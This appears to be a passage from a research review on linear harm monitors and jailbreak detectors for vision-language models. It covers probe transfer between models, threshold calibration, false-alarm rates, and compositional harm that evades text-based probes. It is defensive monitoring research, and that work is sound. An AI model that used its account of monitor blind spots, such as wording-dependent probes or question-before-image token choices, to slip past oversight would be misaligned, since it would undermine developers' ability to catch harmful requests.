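Emotion is also distinct from harmfulness. A frightened face may belong to a victim or to a child on a roller coaster, and instructions for making a poison need not express any emotion. Still, the two overlap in Qwen3-VL. When Xing and colleagues asked the model to choose between "safe" and "dangerous" for AffectNet faces, adding its anger vector cut the odds of "safe" to about a quarter of their original value, and adding its fear vector cut them to about a third. Happiness moved the judgement toward "safe", while disgust and sadness had inconsistent effects across the two sets of faces. These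 were Qwen3-VL's own vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have the same effects in another model.

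## Moving harm monitors between models

A monitor reads a model's activations without changing them, which should make it easier to move than a steering vector. But a monitor needs an alarm threshold, and thresholds transfer badly. Researchers have moved harm monitors between text models, and even into the early-fusion Gemma 4 12B, with little loss of accuracy. Those tests used only text, so they don't show whether a moved monitor would detect a harmful image.

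### What a monitor consists of

A simple monitor gives an input $x$ the score

$$s(x) = w^\top h_p^{(l)}(x)$$

and raises an alarm if $s(x) > \theta$. Here $h_p^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $p$, $w$ is a harmfulness direction and $\theta$ is the threshold. All four choices have to suit the new model. With the wrong layer or position, the activation may not contain the harm yet, or may no longer contain it. With the wrong threshold, the monitor can flag almost everything or almost nothing, even if harmful inputs still score higher than harmless ones.

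In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for vision-language models from a list of words typical of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". At each layer, they multiplied the last token's activation by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, then measured how closely the result matched the list. Using six unsafe and six safe prompts, they found the range of layers where this score separated the two groups better than at the last layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29. The monitor adds up the scores over those layers.

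The table shows the results as AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Model | XSTest (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigStep (pictures of instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

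Detection performance depends heavily on the choice of layers. In a separate test on the FigStep pictures, AUROC was 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 with only the unselected layers. The refusal signal also peaked later for jailbreaks with generated images than for text-only ones, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the extra processing needed to combine image and text. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* found almost no such delay when only one word or one part of the picture changed, so the jailbreaks' indirect wording may explain part of the delay.

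In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) detected jailbreaks using statistics on the model's activations instead of refusal words. They chose layers using pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as one asking how to "snipe" a bargain on a shopping site and one asking how to snipe a person there. A small network then compressed the last token's activation to 256 numbers. One version of their detector, MCD, models each training data set as a cluster and compares an input's distance to the nearest harmless cluster with its distance to the nearest malicious one. On a test that included a type of jailbreak absent from training, MCD reached an AUROC of 0.986 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.6 and 0.981 at layer 22 of Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.901 and 0.799 for HiddenDetect.

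Differences between data sets may account for much of these scores. Hua and colleagues also tested a detector that had never been trained on an attack and measured only how far an input lay from familiar harmless examples. It reached 0.994 on an easier test, so detecting unfamiliar inputs was almost enough on that test. This approach can mistake new harmless material for attacks. When the team tested another detector trained only on harmless examples and added harmless images from other fields, including medicine, to the test, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

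### False alarms when harm is rare

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at the threshold a developer would use. Suppose 2% of harmless requests score higher than every harmful request, and the other 98% score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.98, but a monitor limited to a 1% false-alarm rate catches none of the harmful requests.

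In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured how much this matters for real detectors. The study tested 12 text models or model variants of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using directions computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The first three rows below are averages over those models, and the other rows are separate safety classifiers. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful.

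| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% | 7.4% |
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 70.6% | 6.6% |
| Angle to a learned direction | 0.962 | 60.7% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 30.4% | 3.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 99.6% | 9.1% |

All three activation-based methods have an AUROC above 0.96, but the best catches 80% of harmful requests and the worst 61%. A high AUROC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a detector will catch most attacks under a strict threshold, although Hua and colleagues argue from their detector's high AUROC that it would.

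The last column comes from a short calculation. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the monitor flags a share $T$ of harmful requests and $F$ of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F} .$$

If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a monitor with $T = 80\%$ and $F = 1\%$ raises 800 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. At the threshold that Hua and colleagues used for LLaVA, MCD caught 97.2% of attacks and flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs. In the same traffic, it would catch 972 harmful requests and flag about 152,000 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 157 would be correct. This problem is easy to miss in their test because half of the inputs were harmful. A monitor with this false-alarm rate could still help choose which requests to send to a slower, more accurate check, but it would not be useful for blocking requests outright.

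### Two directions in the same layer

Llorente-Saguer also found that the harmfulness direction depends heavily on how a researcher reads a layer's activations. One method takes the activation at the last token, after the chat template. Another, max-pooling, takes the largest value in each activation dimension across all the request's tokens. In four chat models, the two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart at the same layer (a cosine of 0.29).

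Removing the last-token direction from the activations lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 for monitors that read the last token, but changed it by no more than 0.02 for monitors that used max-pooling. A direction is therefore specific to the reading method as well as to the model. Part of the angle may come from max-pooling, because it combines values from different tokens into a vector that no single token has.

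Prompt formatting also affects detection. When the last token was used in both cases, putting the prompts into the chat template raised the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 69% to 91%. If two teams probe different models using different token positions or templates, they could easily mistake the effect of those choices for an effect of fusion design.

The study also includes direct evidence from Qwen3.5, a model family trained jointly on images and text. Directions computed in its 2B, 4B and 9B versions detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Joint training therefore doesn't prevent a model from representing harmful text linearly, at least in a family with an image encoder.

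### From a base model to its successors

A harm monitor moves most easily to a model trained from the same weights. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training data came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

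The direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, which the probes were not trained on. Geometry explains part of this robustness. If rotation by an angle $\phi$ were the only change and both groups were round clouds of equal size, the probe would keep $\cos\phi$ of the separation between them, or 82% at 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation is in directions that do not affect the probe's output.

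Thresholds transferred much less well, even between datasets on the same model. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. At their default threshold, the four base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. When applied to the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign but harmful-sounding prompts.

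The probes may partly detect alarming language instead of harm. On XSTest, they reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, well above the 0.73 of a classifier that used only the text's characters. On OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. Dependence on wording would be a serious weakness in a monitor that has to recognise harm in pictures.

A harm monitor can fail even when it is moved between related models. Llorente-Saguer found that safety and chat training rotated the harmfulness direction in Gemma 3 1B by 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.92 in the chat model, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read activations during the response, moving them from chat models back to their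 base models. AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.72 in Mistral and from 1.00 to 0.70 in Llama.

### Between model families

The same study found that the probes' weight vectors in Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 were almost at right angles to each other, with cosine similarities below 0.02. Moving a monitor between unrelated models therefore requires a map between their activation spaces, as moving a steering vector does.

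Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fitted such maps on 600 unlabelled sentences and moved probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models. They read the last token 60% of the way through each network. On XSTest, difference-in-means probes had a median AUROC of 0.97 after the move, compared with 0.98 for probes computed in the receiving model.

The six models include Gemma 4 12B and two text models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3. On hh-rlhf, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the typical probe moved into Gemma 4 12B did at least as well as the model's own probe. Alpman and Altun don't discuss fusion design, but this result is good evidence that early fusion doesn't by itself prevent a harm monitor from transferring, at least for text.

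The type of probe made a large difference. Logistic probes did worse, averaging 0.91 on XSTest after the move, because they rely more on directions along which activations vary little, and those directions match poorly between models. More flexible maps also did worse than a simple rotation, even though they fitted the 600 sentences better, because they shrink some directions that a probe needs but along which ordinary sentences vary little.

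The threshold failed again when it was set on one data set and used on another. Alpman and Altun chose it to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection data set. On XSTest's safe prompts, the false-alarm rate was 31% for moved probes and 27% for the receiving models' own probes, so most of the problem came from the change of data. With a threshold set on other safe XSTest prompts, false alarms returned to about 5%. The moved probes then caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the models' own probes.

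Moving a probe often saves little work. On XSTest, a moved probe was worth no more than four labelled examples in the new model, and on hh-rlhf it was worth 19. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe whenever the original examples are available, and moving it only when those examples have been deleted, are private or are held by another company.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. This gives a probe the same coordinates in every model, with no need to fit a map between them. They report that transfer sometimes fails even when the receiving model's activations contain the property being monitored. In Alpman and Altun's comparison on XSTest, at a 5% false-alarm rate, this method with difference-in-means probes caught 41%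 of unsafe prompts, about half as many as the rotation.

How well a monitor transfers also depends on what it detects. When the label was whether the receiving model would give in to a user's mistaken opinion, AUROC fell from 0.78 for the model's own difference-in-means probes to 0.71 for moved ones. Different models gave in on different cases, so some of the old labels were wrong for the new model. A monitor for harmful content should therefore transfer more reliably than one that predicts refusal, which also varies between models.

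### Harm that exists only in the combination

In compositional harm, an image and a question are each harmless alone but dangerous together. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a fire paired with a question from someone who feels very cold and asks for the warmest spot to put their hands. A monitor trained on harmful text could easily miss this, because the question contains no harmful words.

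The choice of which tokens to monitor can alone make detection impossible. If the question comes before the image in a model with causal attention, the activations at the question's tokens contain no information about the image. A monitor that max-pools over those tokens would give the same score whether the photograph showed a fire or a radiator. Reading the last token avoids this problem, but the monitor's direction may still respond mainly to harmful wording, which strongly affected the refusal signal in Xiao and colleagues' paired requests.

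Lee and colleagues tested each example in four versions, replacing the image, the question, both or neither with harmless alternatives. The same design can show whether a monitor detects the combination. Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 1 gives these scores:

| | Generic question | Question about warming hands |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless photograph | 0 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of a fire | 0.2 | 0.3 |

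The effect of the combination is $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0 = 0$. The monitor responds slightly to the fire and to the question, but not to the danger of combining them. Lowering the threshold below 0.3 would catch this request but also flag many ordinary ones about fires.

A monitor trained on the right examples may do better. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse compositional harm, then tested nine ways of finding a direction or a small set of directions that detects such harm. On new examples, most reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 1.00. Difference in means, the kind of probe that transferred best between text models, was among the weaker methods at 0.83, while several methods that correct for how much activations vary, including a logistic probe, scored 1.00.

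The perfect scores may not reflect harm, however. Only the dangerous version paired a specific question with the image it was written for. The other versions used a generic question, a substitute image or both. A probe could therefore distinguish the dangerous version by detecting that the question fits the image. Harmless questions written for harmless images would be the right control. The study also didn't test a monitor trained on harmful text, so how often it would miss compositional harm is still unknown.

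Other kinds of detectors have this problem too. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested pairs of images that are safe individually but harmful side by side. Four commercial moderation services caught 10% to 30% of the harmful pairs, and general-purpose models caught 40% to 71%. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that training detectors on labelled examples helps with similar cases but transfers poorly to other kinds of harm.

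### Checks for a move to an early-fusion model

The evidence suggests the following steps for moving a monitor from an adapter-based model, such as LLaVA, to an early-fusion one, such as Chameleon or Gemma 4 12B. These steps are an inference, because the transfer tests used text and the image studies built their monitors separately in each model.

1. Find the layer and token position again. Matching layers by relative depth is only a starting point; in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, a learned matching of layers worked much better for moving steering vectors. In Chameleon, the positions tested should include the end-of-image token. The prompt format and the order of image and question should stay the same in both models.
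2. Re-centre the activations in each model with its own neutral images, so that the presence of an image doesn't raise or lower every score.
3. Fit a map on paired activations at the chosen positions, using varied images as well as text. A difference-in-means direction and a rotation are sensible defaults.
4. Set the threshold on harmless inputs like those the new model will receive, with separate checks for requests with and without images. A threshold for 1% false alarms is hard to set with few examples, since even 1,000 harmless inputs should produce only about ten alarms.
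5. Test the monitor on harmful images that contain no writing, and on compositional examples with matched harmless pairs. The test should also include harmless pictures that look alarming, such as film stills and kitchen knives. Developers should report how much harm the monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, and compare it with a classifier that has access only to the text.

The last step requires labelled harmful images, which developers could also use to train a new probe in the early-fusion model. If a few examples help as much with images as they did with text on XSTest, the new probe will often be the better monitor. The moved probe would still be useful for research as a test of whether the two models represent harm similarly.
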